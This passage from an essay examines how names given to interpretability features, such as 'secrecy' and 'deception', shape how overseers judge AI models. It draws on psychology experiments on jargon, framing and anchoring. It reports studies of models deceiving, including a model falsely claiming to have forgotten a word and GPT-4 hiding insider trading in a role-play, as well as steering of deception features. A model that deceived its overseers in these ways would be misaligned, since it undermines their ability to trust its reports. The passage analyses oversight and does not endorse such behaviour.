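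A label's effect also depends on whether the reader's own community uses it. *Label Entrenchment Heuristic in Political Communities* (Molnar and Sloman, 2025) found that American partisans rated a circular explanation as more informative if either party's supporters commonly used its label. The partisans found the explanation more persuasive if the label was common on their own side.

Putting some trust in words that experts share is usually reasonable, because experts often do know more about them. It is a mistake when the experts know nothing beyond the label. Repeated use in system cards and research papers could make a term such as "evaluation awareness" seem more explanatory, even if nobody had learned anything new about the components it labels. Engineers at one company might also find their own terms more convincing than another company's. Both claims are guesses based on experiments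 about diagnoses and politics.

### When an unfamiliar word works too

If an invented name can satisfy people, the problem isn't limited to familiar words. Cruz and Lombrozo (2025), in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, studied technical terms in nine experiments with 6,698 participants. One explanation concerned why some sweets give off light when crushed. The circular version restated that crushing them can produce light. The complete version said that crushing sugar creates static electricity, and that the energy from its discharges ends up as visible light. The researchers either added jargon, such as "charged leptons", or used it in place of plain text.

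| Explanation | Change in satisfaction when jargon was added | Change when jargon replaced plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Circular | +0.68 | +0.40 |
| Minimal | −0.02 | −0.31 |
| Complete | −0.08 | −0.39 |

The changes are in rating points, and the two smallest are not statistically significant. Jargon helped only the circular explanations. People noticed the gap in a circular explanation when it had no jargon, but they seem to have assumed that technical terms filled it. Invented words such as "dryholysis" had the same effect.

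After reading a circular explanation with jargon, participants also rated themselves as better able to explain the phenomenon. They then wrote their own explanations, fewer than a quarter of which contained any technical terms. On average, other people rated these explanations higher than the writers had expected, so jargon had not made the writers overconfident. But when people had read jargon and then used none, their self-ratings before writing did not reliably predict how good other people thought their explanations were. Their self-ratings after writing were better predictors. Trying to explain the phenomenon also roughly halved the advantage that jargon had given the original explanation.

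Dashboards often resemble the circular case, because they show a label and an activation but not how one part of the model affects another. A familiar word might be riskier there than a technical one. In these experiments, people found explanations harder to understand when jargon replaced plain text, which could prompt some of them to ask what the jargon meant. A familiar word like "secrecy" may not prompt that question. This is a conjecture, because the experiments did not compare familiar words with unfamiliar ones.

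### Names for ambiguous drawings

Words can also affect how people reproduce something they have seen. In an experiment published in 1932, the psychologists Carmichael, Hogan and Walter showed people twelve simple, ambiguous figures and named an object before each one. One figure was two circles joined by a line. Some participants heard that it resembled eyeglasses, and others that it resembled a dumbbell. When they later drew the figures from memory, their drawings tended to look more like the objects they had heard named.

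Psychologists often cite this as evidence that words change memory, but later experiments made that less clear. In 1939, Hanawalt and Demarest gave people the words only when it was time to draw, and the words still influenced the drawings. A word can therefore affect a drawing after the memory has formed, perhaps because people use it to fill in what they have forgotten. In 1954, Prentice asked people to recognise the original figures instead of drawing them and found no effect of the names. In 1972, Daniel used different shapes and found that recognition did shift towards the named object. The evidence that names affect drawings is therefore stronger than the evidence that they permanently alter what people remember.

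Features whose activating texts can be read in several ways would be most susceptible to this effect. An auditor might read texts about a press officer declining to comment and a friend planning a surprise party, see the label "secrecy", and a week later write a report that describes the examples as more furtive than they were. If the distortion arises during the writing, the auditor could avoid it by rereading the texts first.

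### What "secrecy" leads a reader to expect

The label on entry 20417, "secrecy", summarises the texts that activate the feature. A reader who knows the word will expect much more of the feature than that summary supports.

Some of these expectations are about what activates the feature. A reader would expect it to be active on passwords, sealed letters and non-disclosure agreements, but the explainer's examples were all passages in which a speaker held something back.

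People keep secrets for reasons, so an auditor may also look for a motive inside the model. The activating texts don't show why the feature was active in this reply. The cause could have been the company's instruction, "do not give out discount codes", which came before the reply.

Readers also tend to assume that a secrecy feature makes a model secretive. A developer could test this by sending the customer's request 100 times with the feature left alone and 100 times with it set to zero. Suppose the model refuses 96 times with the feature left alone and 94 times with it set to zero. The feature would then be active when the model withholds information but do little to cause the withholding. "Secrecy" would still accurately describe the texts that activate the feature, but the feature's activity would be a bad explanation of the refusal.

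The word on the dashboard makes it easy to feel that somebody has already found all of this out, whereas the auditor would have known it still had to be done if the dashboard had shown only a number.

### McDermott's G0034

McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, criticised researchers for giving parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL", which he called wishful mnemonics. A researcher who names a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what the program was supposed to demonstrate. McDermott thought the researcher was the person most likely to be misled by the name.

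McDermott proposed calling the loop "G0034" and then seeing whether the researcher could convince anyone that it "implements some part of understanding". If the researcher could, the original name would be justified. McDermott objected to researchers using mental terms before they had the evidence, not to the terms themselves.

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) revived the argument, applied it to machine learning, and extended it from parts of programs to whole systems and tests. Her examples include an IBM executive's claim that the company's Watson system could "read" all the world's medical texts in seconds, and a remark by AlphaGo's lead researcher that the Go-playing program only "thought" it would win towards the end of a match. She also criticises the names of benchmarks. When a program beat the human score on the General Language Understanding Evaluation, headlines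 said it understood language better than people, although the test covered only a narrow part of that ability. The name of a test is still no evidence of what it measures, even though models have become far more capable since 2021.

Mitchell argues that such words can mislead the public and journalists, and can unconsciously shape how experts think about their own systems, even if specialists use them only as shorthand and know what they mean. AlphaGo calculated an estimate of its chances of winning, so the remark that it "thought it would win" had a fairly precise meaning for its developers, but newspaper readers could not have known that the "thought" was a number.

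Her examples show that people talk this way, but not how much the words change anyone's beliefs. The experiments on invented diagnoses come closer to measuring this, and they partly support her, because even professionals slightly preferred an empty label that was in common use.

### When a mental term might be justified

A programmer named McDermott's loop "UNDERSTAND" before it had done anything, whereas researchers label a language model's features after observing when they are active, so they start with some evidence. A defender of mental terms can argue that enough further evidence would justify a word such as "belief". On this view, refusing the word would also have a drawback if it helped researchers correctly predict what the model would do next and a plainer description did not.

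*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes distinctions that help show how much evidence is enough, including one between a vehicle and its content. The vehicle is the thing inside the model, such as a direction in its activations, and the content is what that thing represents. People use "feature" for both. A "secrecy feature" could therefore mean a component that represents secrecy, but a less careful reader might think the component is itself secretive.

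A proposition is also distinct from the system's attitude to it. A model might represent "the customer does not know the code" as a fact about the world or as something to keep true. Only the second would resemble an intention to keep a secret. By the standard philosophical definition, deception also requires an intention to cause a false belief, and lying requires that speakers don't believe what they say. Williams and colleagues consider it highly controversial whether even the most advanced models have beliefs and intentions in the relevant sense.

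Research on "belief" shows how the evidence for a mental term can improve. In 2023, Azaria and Tom Mitchell showed that a classifier could predict from a model's activations whether a statement was true, and described this as extracting the model's "internal belief". The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann found that classifiers of this kind often failed on new types of statement. They also argued that a state counts as a belief only if the model uses it in a way that leads to behaviour appropriate to its content. Marks and Tegmark then built better datasets and changed the activations directly to see whether the outputs changed as expected. Herrmann and Levinstein have since proposed four criteria for belief, which a component can meet to varying degrees.

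Claims about "introspection" in models similarly became narrower and better supported. Early studies tested only whether models' statements about themselves were accurate. Philosophers pointed out that a model could be accurate because it had been trained on text about similar systems. Binder and colleagues therefore tested whether a model could predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on the first one's outputs. Researchers at Anthropic later altered a model's internal states and tested whether it could detect the change. Lederman and Mahowald concluded that these results showed that a model could detect that something had changed, but did not show that it had direct access to what the change was.

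### What evidence would settle a case

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang et al., 2026) distinguishes several claims that a single word can conflate. The weakest is that researchers can recover some information from a component. This does not imply a stronger claim, that the model uses the information. In human vision, for example, scientists can tell what category of object someone is looking at from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how the person classifies the object.

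Showing what role a component has takes more than showing that it affects behavior. Silencing one brain region in zebra finches disrupts their singing at once, but their singing recovers after permanent damage to the same region, so the immediate effect came partly from upsetting other circuits. Language models present a similar difficulty, because later parts of a model can compensate when researchers remove an earlier one. If a model becomes more open when a developer turns down a "secrecy" feature, the feature matters in some way, but its role might be quite different from keeping secrets.

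Researchers can narrow down the role by comparing the mental term with a plainer rival. "Polite refusal" would also account for the activity of entry 20417 in the discount case. The two descriptions make different predictions in other situations:

| Situation | If the feature tracks secrecy | If it tracks polite refusal |
|---|---|---|
| The model has the code, and politely refuses to share it | Active | Active |
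| The model has no code, and politely turns the customer down | Inactive | Active |
| The model has the code, and changes the subject without refusing | Active | Inactive |

Steering gives a second test. If the feature helps the model keep secrets, turning it down should make the model more likely to reveal the code in the first and third situations, but should not make it invent a code in the second. If the model does invent codes, the feature probably has more to do with refusing requests than with hiding information.

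A sceptic in McDermott's tradition could accept "secrecy" if it passed both tests and if researchers who had seen the evidence with the feature identified only by a number agreed that the word fitted. A defender should drop the word if "polite refusal" predicted the results equally well, or if the model did not use the feature. Neither result would justify "deception", which would also require evidence that the model represents what the customer believes and acts to make that belief false.

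The two sides could agree on all of these results and still disagree about the label. Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria allow a component to be somewhat belief-like, which is useful to specialists who know which criteria it meets. A dashboard that shows only the word "belief" leaves out the degree, and an overseer is likely to interpret the word as they would for a person. A mental term can therefore mislead overseers even when it is well supported in a research paper.

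## Does an alarming or reassuring word change the verdict?

The closest tests of whether overseers would react differently to "secrecy" and "discretion" come from psychology and medicine, where researchers have given the same case different names.

### One interview, two introductions

In an experiment published in 1974, the psychologists Langer and Abelson showed clinicians a videotaped interview with a man who had recently applied for a job. They told half of the clinicians that he was a job applicant and the other half that he was a patient. Clinicians trained in behaviour therapy, which focuses on observable behaviour, described him as fairly well adjusted in both cases. Psychoanalytically trained clinicians described him as more disturbed if they had been told he was a patient.

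Some difference would have been reasonable, because people in treatment are more likely than job applicants to have psychological problems. The experiment doesn't show how much difference would have been reasonable. But both groups of clinicians were given the same word and watched the same tape, so their training probably affected how much they relied on the word.

A longer look at a person may not reduce the effect of an expectation. Langer and Abelson cite a 1970 study of simulated job interviews in which interviewers expected either a warm or a cold applicant. The expectation affected their ratings afterwards, and the length of the interview (10, 20 or 30 minutes) made no difference.

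One reason may be what Darley and Gross (1983) call cognitive confirmation, in which people selectively interpret and remember the same conduct in ways that fit their expectations. In their experiment, students who knew only whether a girl came from a richer or poorer background gave similar estimates of her ability. Students who also watched her perform ambiguously on a test disagreed much more, and they saw signs of whichever level of ability they had expected.

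Noticing loaded language does not reliably protect readers from its influence either. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Words Matter* describes a study in which 413 medical students and residents read one of two notes about the same hypothetical man, who had sickle cell disease and was in pain. In the neutral note, his girlfriend was by his side and would need to go home soon. In the other, she was lying on the bed with her shoes on and wanted a bus token. Readers of the second note formed more negative opinions of the patient and chose to treat his pain less aggressively, even if they recognised the language as stigmatising. The notes differed in small details as well as in tone, so the effect was not due to word choice alone.

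### "Cancer", "neoplasm" and "lesion"

Some prostate cancers grow so slowly that doctors recommend monitoring them instead of treating them at once. Bell, Boroumand and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of diagnostic labels and management benefit to harms information*, tested whether a milder name would make people more willing to accept monitoring. In two online experiments, 1,340 Australian men and 1,435 Australian women with male partners imagined that a biopsy had found a low-risk condition in them or their partner. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of three names for the condition: "low-risk prostate cancer", "neoplasm" or "lesion".

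Participants then chose between monitoring and a treatment meant to cure the condition (surgery or radiotherapy). Half read only a description of the options. The other half also saw diagrams showing how often each option led to sexual, bladder and bowel problems, and how often the disease had spread after 15 years. The table gives the share who chose surgery or radiotherapy.

| Group | "Cancer" | "Neoplasm" | "Lesion" |
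|---|---|---|---|
| Men, description only | 16.5% | 12.6% | 14.3% |
| Men, with figures | 12.5% | 7.3% | 15.3% |
| Women, description only | 27.4% | 20.8% | 15.8% |
| Women, with figures | 17.1% | 14.8% | 18.5% |

The label alone had a clear effect only among women who had no figures. Using "lesion" instead of "cancer" reduced their preference for treatment by 11.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 18.9). This gap disappeared among women who saw the figures. The figures also reduced the preference for treating "cancer" by 10.3 points, nearly as much as changing the word did.

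Women's average anxiety about the diagnosis was 6.3 out of 10 with "cancer" and 6.0 with "lesion". That difference could be due to chance, so it is unclear whether the milder word worked by calming them. They may instead have inferred from the doctor's choice of word how serious the condition was. That is a sensible inference for someone with no better information, and it would explain why the word mattered less once they had figures.

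All three labels began with "low-risk", which may have weakened the effect of "cancer". The cancer label also included a grade, "Gleason group 1", that the others lacked, so the labels differed by more than a single word. Participants were also only imagining a diagnosis.

### What tasting did to "75% lean"

"Patient" and "cancer" can both convey information, which makes it hard to say how much of the reaction to them is bias. Levin and Gaeth, in *How Consumers are Affected by the Framing of Attribute Information*, avoided this problem by describing ground beef as either "75% lean" or "25% fat", which are equivalent. According to Coglode's *Framing*, the study had 96 participants. They rated the "lean" beef more favourably, but the difference was smaller after they tasted it.

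Levin and Gaeth explain this with an averaging model. Each piece of information has a value *s* and a weight *w*, and the judgment is

(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + ...) / (w₁ + w₂ + ...)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that people start with a general opinion of beef worth 4 out of 7, and that the word "lean" is worth 6 and "fat" is worth 2. The opinion and each word have a weight of 1, and a taste has a weight of 2.

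| Basis for the judgment | "75% lean" | "25% fat" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| General opinion and label | (4 + 6) / 2 = 5 | (4 + 2) / 2 = 3 | 2 |
| Plus a taste worth 5 to everyone | (4 + 6 + 10) / 4 = 5 | (4 + 2 + 10) / 4 = 4 | 1 |
| Plus a taste worth 6 after "lean" and 4 after "fat" | (4 + 6 + 12) / 4 = 5.5 | (4 + 2 + 8) / 4 = 3.5 | 2 |

In the second row, tasting the beef halves the label's share of the total weight and so halves the gap. The third row adds cognitive confirmation, which means the label also affects how the beef seems to taste, and the gap is as large as if nobody had tasted it.

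This may explain why evidence outweighed the name in only some of these experiments. The figures on side effects were specific and hard to reinterpret, whereas twenty more minutes of interview gave people more behaviour to interpret according to their expectations. An auditor who suspects "deception" may learn more from a count of how often the model's statements were false than from fifty ambiguous transcripts.

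The effect also depends on whether the reader cares about the property described. Braun, Gaeth and Levin (1997), in *Framing Effects with Differential Impact*, gave people chocolate in realistic packaging labelled "20% fat" or "80% fat-free". After a taste test, the wording affected only the women, who cared more about fat content. A safety auditor might therefore react more strongly to the name "deception" than an engineer looking for formatting errors.

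### Words that developers have chosen

Whenever developers report on a component that is relevant to safety, they have to choose between words that differ in tone. Their reports usually include a caveat, but the same measurements would often have supported a different name.

Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word. It claimed it had, although its design makes forgetting impossible. A feature for "internal conflicts or dilemmas" was active just before the reply. When the researchers raised the feature to twice its maximum value, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not forget. The label "internal conflict" describes the texts that activate the feature, but it could easily lead a reader to imagine a model struggling with its conscience. "Honesty" would have described the feature's effect in this case, and that label might have reassured a reader who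 saw the feature active just before a false statement.

Researchers sometimes choose a name before they find the component it refers to. In 2025, Anthropic researchers published a method that starts from the name and description of a trait, such as "evil". A model answers questions under instructions to show the trait and under instructions to avoid it, and the average difference in its activations between the two sets of answers becomes the "evil" direction. The direction therefore depends on how somebody described evil. The same year, OpenAI researchers found a feature first and named it afterwards. It strongly influenced whether narrow training on bad examples made a model misbehave more widely, and they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Many of the texts that activated it most were quotations from morally questionable characters, so "villains' dialogue" might have fitted those texts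 too.

Anthropic's work on emotions uses two terms that are easy to confuse, "emotion concept" and "functional emotion". *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) reviews Anthropic's report of 171 internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, including frustration and desperation. These representations followed the emotional tone of a conversation and influenced what the model wrote. Anthropic concluded that the model has "functional emotions", but said it was not claiming that Claude feels anything. A model represents an emotion concept, as a novelist might, but a "functional emotion" sounds like something the model has.

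The review finds only partial support for the stronger term. Human emotions have variable neural signatures, unlike the consistent ones in Claude. Human emotions also reorganise attention, motivation and the speed of decisions, whereas the representations in Claude only changed its output.

Such names can alarm well-informed people. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Does Learning Require Feeling?*, host Nathan Labenz was "a bit alarmed" by the few examples Anthropic had shared from Claude Mythos Preview, which showed negative valence on the first token of every session, the word "Human". The first token of a text often has unusual activations because of its position, so the valence reading may have little to do with the word's meaning, even though it sounds as if the model dislikes people.

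Anthropic took more care over a 2026 paper that compared part of a model's processing to a "global workspace", which in one theory of consciousness makes information available across the whole brain. The company published commentaries by outside experts, one of which included an independent replication of some findings. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, agreed that the model "approximates the functional architecture of conscious processing". They also urged caution about comparing it to humans, because it has no body, no lasting memory of events and a different sense of self.

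### What counts as "deception"

Researchers who study deception in models often define it by a rule that may not match what readers understand by the word. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) counts a reply as non-deceptive if the model reveals a secret key and as deceptive otherwise. The researchers steered one feature at a time by adding or subtracting five times its original activation. If this flipped a reply from one category to the other, they stored the feature as a "deception feature", collecting 112 in total.

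Under this rule, a model that openly refuses to share the key counts as deceptive, and so does the customer-service model that declined to share a discount code. "Key-withholding features" would be a duller but more accurate name for what the test measures.

Components with the same name can also behave differently. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) derived directions from lies a model was instructed to tell and from lies it told spontaneously, using either the prompt or the response. The researchers then suppressed each direction on prompts that tended to produce spontaneous lies, and a judge scored how deceptive the replies were. The table shows the average fabrication scores, compared with 6.2 without steering.

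| Direction suppressed | Mild suppression | Strong suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies, from the prompt | 1.0 | 3.7 |
| Instructed lies, from the response | 1.1 | 10.9 |
| Spontaneous lies, from the prompt | 1.4 | 9.1 |
| Spontaneous lies, from the response | 2.3 | 35.8 |
| Six random directions | 4.5 to 7.0 | 3.1 to 11.8 |

Mildly suppressing any of the four directions reduced fabrication more than suppressing random directions did, which is some evidence that the name fits. Strongly suppressing the last of the four made fabrication almost six times worse, although the replies also became less coherent. A developer who reports having "suppressed the deception direction" could therefore have made fabrication either better or worse.

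Breaking a component into smaller features can make its serious-sounding name look ordinary. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to break down a "refusal direction" and found features for hedging, official-sounding language, polite phrasing and apology. Only one feature, which writes the standard opening of a refusal, carried the direction's causal effect. The name "apologetic opening" doesn't suggest, as "refusal" does, that the model has made a decision.

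It can also be hard to tell deception from acting. In one test, GPT-4 played a stock trader who received an insider tip, used it, and hid this from a manager. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that the test supplied both the role and the pressure, so it showed that the model could continue a story about a deceitful trader, not that the model had formed an aim to deceive. A feature active in such a test could reasonably be labeled either "deception" or "role-play".

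### The "deception" features and claims of consciousness

That ambiguity is central to a dispute over an experiment by Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*. They first prompted several chatbots to focus continuously on their own focusing. Most then claimed to have some subjective experience, though they almost never did so after other prompts.

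To find out whether these claims of consciousness were only role-play, the researchers tested Llama 3.3 70B, an open model with a public dictionary of features. They picked features whose labels mentioned deception or role-play, gave the model the same prompt, and asked, "Are you subjectively conscious in this moment?" If the model were role-playing, turning these features up should have produced more such claims.

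The opposite happened. The model said yes in 96% of 50 trials when two to four of the features were suppressed together, and in 16% when the features were amplified. Berg and colleagues concluded that models "may be roleplaying their denials of experience rather than their affirmations", but emphasised that this was not direct evidence of consciousness.

They also steered the features one at a time, with ten runs at each setting. Without steering, the model said yes 30% of the time. Berg and colleagues give these results for the strongest settings:

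| Label of the feature | Yes when suppressed | Yes when amplified |
|---|---|---|
| "The assistant is actively roleplaying a character or persona" | 100% | 10% |
| "Instructions to maintain roleplay by concealing artificial nature" | 100% | 0% |
| "Characters pretending or feigning behavior" | 90% | 30% |
| "Maintaining deception or cover stories through careful actions" | 90% | 0% |
| "Tactical deception and misdirection methods" | 70% | 10% |
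| "Acts of deception and dishonesty" | 60% | 10% |

The feature with the most explicit deception label had the weakest effect when suppressed, and the two whose labels mention role-play had the strongest. With ten runs each, these differences are only suggestive, but they don't support preferring "deception" as the group's name.

The researchers' main argument that the features track honesty rests on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The model's answers were truthful 44% of the time with the features suppressed and 20% with them amplified. The paper gives no figure for the model without steering, so the gap could mean that suppression made the model more truthful or that amplification damaged its answers. The language model that scored the answers had to label each one "truthful" or "deceptive", with no option for an honest mistake, so any false answer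 counted as deception.

Steering can produce false answers without involving deceit. *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* reports that removing 200 features from another model seemed to greatly change when it declined to answer, but a check of the answers showed that it was making more things up. Its wrong answers about familiar subjects rose from 62% to 77%, and its correct ones fell from 8% to zero.

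Developers have trained many chatbots to say they are not conscious. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (Kaiser and Enderby, 2026) suggests that the features may track "compliance with post-training". If so, suppressing them could put the model into a different state in which it believes it is conscious, but would not uncover a hidden belief.

Their own experiment tested whether models' denials were truthful. They trained classifiers on a model's activations, using questions with known answers. In some training examples, they instructed the model to answer yes or no regardless of the truth, so that a classifier could learn to separate the model's answer from what it represented as true. On questions about consciousness, Qwen3-32B's average probability of answering yes was 98% for humans and 16% for itself. The best classifier estimated the probability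 that the model represented yes as true at 98% for humans and 9% for itself. When the researchers instructed the model to always answer yes, it did, but that classifier still put the probability that the model represented itself as conscious below 35%.

This is evidence against a hidden belief in consciousness, but it doesn't settle the dispute. Kaiser and Enderby did not use the self-focusing prompt or suppress any features, and the instruction to say yes easily shifted the results of their two other classifiers. Training could also have changed what a model represents as true about itself, as well as what it says.

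Berg and colleagues anticipated the objection about training. They applied the same steering to requests for violent, toxic, sexual, political and self-harm content, which models also learn to avoid. Suppressing the features did not lead the models to produce such content, and average ratings stayed between 1.00 and 1.35 on a scale from 1 to 5. This counts against the idea that the features switch off safety training in general. They could still control something narrower, such as the standard disclaimer about being an AI.

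In another of their controls, suppressing the features without the self-focusing prompt produced no claims of experience. If the model had been hiding a standing belief that it was conscious, suppressing "deception" should have revealed it without that prompt too. The researchers instead take the result as a sign that the effect is specific to the self-focused state.

**Does steering just make models say yes?** *Introspection or confusion?* points out that steering adds noise, which pushes a model that almost always answers no towards an even split, whatever the question. If noise were the whole explanation here, steering in either direction would have raised the 30% rate, but amplification lowered it.

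In his interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Berg called the tendency to say yes "a real confound" and pointed to the paper's controls, which he said included other features. But the controls printed in the paper vary the prompt or the topic while steering the same features, so they don't show what suppressing unrelated features would do. Berg also described later, unpublished work on a different technique, in which training a model to notice changes to its activations made it say yes to everything. When he and a collaborator replaced "yes" and "no" with meaningless words, the link to claims of consciousness weakened but did not disappear.

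### Which conclusions need the word

Some of these findings don't depend on what the features are called. With this prompt, suppressing a certain group of features in Llama 3.3 70B made it much more likely to say that it was conscious. That result would have been worth reporting even if the features had been identified only by number.

The claim that the model had been lying before depends on the word "deception". That name makes whatever the model says after suppression seem sincere. "Role-play" is more ambiguous, since the model could be dropping the role of either a conscious being or a modest assistant. If the name were "trained disclaimers", it would be almost unsurprising that suppression made the model disclaim less.

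News outlets described the experiment in very different terms. Live Science presented a handful of labelled features as a general ability in its headline, *Switching off AI's ability to lie*, while The Decoder's headline was about reduced role-play. The Live Science headline gives readers much more reason to think that a machine has confessed.

Berg and colleagues' advice to developers also depends on the name given to the features. They warn that training models not to report experiences could teach them that honest introspection is deceptive, making them harder to monitor. That follows only if the features support honesty.

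### When a strong word is safer

A milder name isn't necessarily more accurate. Doctors have had a similar debate about the name "ductal carcinoma in situ" (DCIS), which refers to abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts of the breast. Dropping "carcinoma" might spare some women unnecessary surgery, but calling the more dangerous cases "lesions" could reassure women who ought to be worried. *Labels, Language, and Other Strategies to Improve Communication* reports that about 20% of cases develop into invasive cancer. *Should low-risk DCIS lose the cancer label?*, a review of the evidence, found a "non-negligible" risk of invasive cancer and death without treatment, though the risk seemed lower for low-risk DCIS.

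Similarly, a component can deserve an alarming name without proof of bad intent. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) found that a model's activations before it made a decision could be used to predict whether it would later behave deceptively. The paper warns that these signals are not direct evidence of deceptive intent. Even so, an overseer deciding whether to let an agent continue needs to know that a lie is likely, so "deception risk" is a better name than "strategic communication", which would hide this.

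Whether the stronger word is worth the extra false alarms depends on how much harm a missed case does. Suppose a feature fires 100 times and the model is deceiving somebody in 10 of those cases. Overseers investigate 90% of the cases if the label is "deception" and 40% if it is "discretion", and they can't tell in advance which cases involve deception. If each investigation takes an hour, the stronger label adds 50 hours of work and catches 5 more deceptions, so it is worth using if missing one does more harm than 10 hours of work. If the model is an agent with access to a company's bank account, missing one almost certainly would.

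This calculation assumes that overseers keep responding to the word. With the label "deception", 81 of their 90 investigations would find nothing wrong, and after a few months they might start to ignore that label too.

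## Do experts adjust away from the first label they see?

An auditor who opens a feature's record usually sees the label early. They should then be able to correct a poor label by reading the texts that activate the feature, as long as they can set aside their first impression. Research on anchoring (the pull of an initial value or description on a later judgment) suggests that experts often adjust only partly away from what they see first. Most of that research uses numbers, so it is indirect evidence about labels.

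### Two explanations of anchoring

In an experiment published in 1974, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune that they had rigged to stop at 10 or 65. Participants said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among participants who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

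Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the anchor and adjust too little. For example, someone who finds anything between 25% and 45% plausible would adjust down from 65% to 45%, or up from 10% to 25%. Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, in *Anchoring effect*, object that plausible anchors also influence people, even though people have no reason to adjust away from them.

They argue instead that anchors work through selective recall. Considering whether the anchor could be the right answer brings to mind facts that fit it, and people then rely on those facts. In one experiment, people considered whether the average German car cost more or less than either 20,000 or 40,000 marks. Those given the higher figure were then quicker to recognise words such as "Mercedes", while those given the lower figure were quicker to recognise the names of cheaper cars.

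Studies have challenged both explanations. Harris and colleagues (2019) failed to replicate a key result behind selective recall, and *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence that people adjust from anchors in one direction. A third theory is that an anchor changes how people use a numerical scale, but not what they believe. If so, an anchor might raise an auditor's estimate of the probability that a model is hiding something without making the auditor more suspicious. Selective recall would be more worrying for labels, because a word could bring fitting evidence to mind as easily as a number could.

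### Measuring the pull

The anchoring index compares how far estimates moved with how far apart the anchors were:

index = (average estimate after the high anchor − average estimate after the low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0% means the anchors made no difference, and 100% means the estimates moved as far as the anchors did. The wheel of fortune experiment had an index of (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 36%.

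Kazak, Zarębska and colleagues (2026), in *The Anchoring Effect in Real Estate Decisions*, asked 170 Polish property professionals to value a flat. Everyone read the same short description, which ended with a proposed price of either 139,000 or 295,000 złoty. The average valuations were 195,882 and 267,508 złoty respectively. The gap between the valuations was therefore 46% of the gap between the proposed prices (71,626 / 156,000), a ratio known as the anchoring index. *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability* reports an index of 67% for estate agents.

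A few very high valuations, including one of 550,000 złoty, raised the Polish figure. With medians instead of averages, the index is 40%. A single index also doesn't show the difference between the two anchors' effects. Five experts who saw no proposed price valued the flat at 217,000 złoty on average. Relative to that average, the high price raised valuations by about 50,500 złoty and the low price reduced them by about 21,100. However, five people are too few for a precise baseline. In Jacowitz and Kahneman's method, a separate group first answers without anchors, and researchers then set the anchors at fixed points in that group's range of answers.

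Kazak and colleagues conclude that experience did not protect people from anchoring, but their main test doesn't show this. They correlated experience with how far people overvalued or undervalued the flat, apparently combining both price groups. If experienced people had resisted both anchors, they would have given higher valuations than inexperienced people in the low-price group and lower ones in the high-price group, and these differences could have cancelled out. A better test would compare the gap between the groups at each level of experience.

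### Estate agents in a real house

In 1987, Northcraft and Neale tested estate agents under more realistic conditions. Plous's textbook chapter *Anchoring and Adjustment* describes how dozens of agents in Tucson, Arizona, each spent twenty minutes looking around one of two houses. They had a ten-page packet with the information they would normally use, including recent sales nearby. The packets for each house were identical except for the listing price. These are the average results for a house with an official appraisal of $135,000:

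| Listing price | Agents' estimate of the appraisal | Lowest offer they would accept |
|---|---|---|
| $119,900 | $114,204 | $111,136 |
| $129,900 | $126,772 | $122,254 |
| $139,900 | $125,041 | $121,884 |
| $149,900 | $128,754 | $123,818 |

For the appraisal, the index between the highest and lowest listing prices is $14,550 / $30,000, or about 49%. Most of the $14,550 difference in average estimates comes from the first row. Raising the listing price from $129,900 to $149,900 increased the average estimate by only about $2,000. With so few agents at each price, this unevenness could be due to chance, but it is a reason not to assume that experts' estimates always move by half the difference between two anchors.

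Only one agent in ten mentioned the listing price among their top three considerations. Some of the others may have been reluctant to admit using it, and some may not have noticed its influence. An auditor's statement that a label did not affect a decision would therefore be weak evidence that it did not.

A listing price contains some information, because sellers normally base it on the property's value. Part of the agents' reaction may therefore have been reasonable, as giving some weight to a competent labeller's label can be. To isolate bias, researchers need an anchor that participants know is uninformative.

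### Sentences and loaded dice

Englich, Mussweiler and Strack used anchors of this kind with legal professionals in *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006). In one study, judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience read about a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. Each then read that the prosecutor demanded either three or nine months on probation, with a clear statement that the number was random. They said whether the demand was too low, too high or just right, then chose a sentence themselves.

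In the next study, junior lawyers determined the demand by rolling dice that the researchers had loaded to produce a three or a nine. The average sentence was about 5.3 months after a three and 7.8 months after a nine, which gives an index of roughly 42%. Englich (2006) reports in *Blind or Biased* that 79% of these lawyers had described the dice roll as irrelevant to their decision.

*Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues) gives the size of the effect in each study. A size of 1 means the two groups' averages differed by one standard deviation, a measure of how much individual sentences varied.

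| Source of the number | Participants | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| A journalist's question | 42 | 0.83 |
| A demand described as random | 39 | 0.71 |
| A dice roll | 52 | 0.80 |

These are large effects, but the samples are small, and the confidence interval for the second study nearly includes zero. The participants also had to compare the number with a suitable sentence before choosing their own. Imhoff and Nickolaus (2021), in *Combined Anchoring*, point out that courts don't require judges to make this comparison, and that anchoring can disappear without it. An auditor makes a similar comparison when asked to rate whether "deception" fits a feature, but not when scrolling past the word.

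In Englich's studies, experienced judges were about as biased as less experienced ones, though they felt more certain of their sentences. How certain people felt was unrelated to how biased they were.

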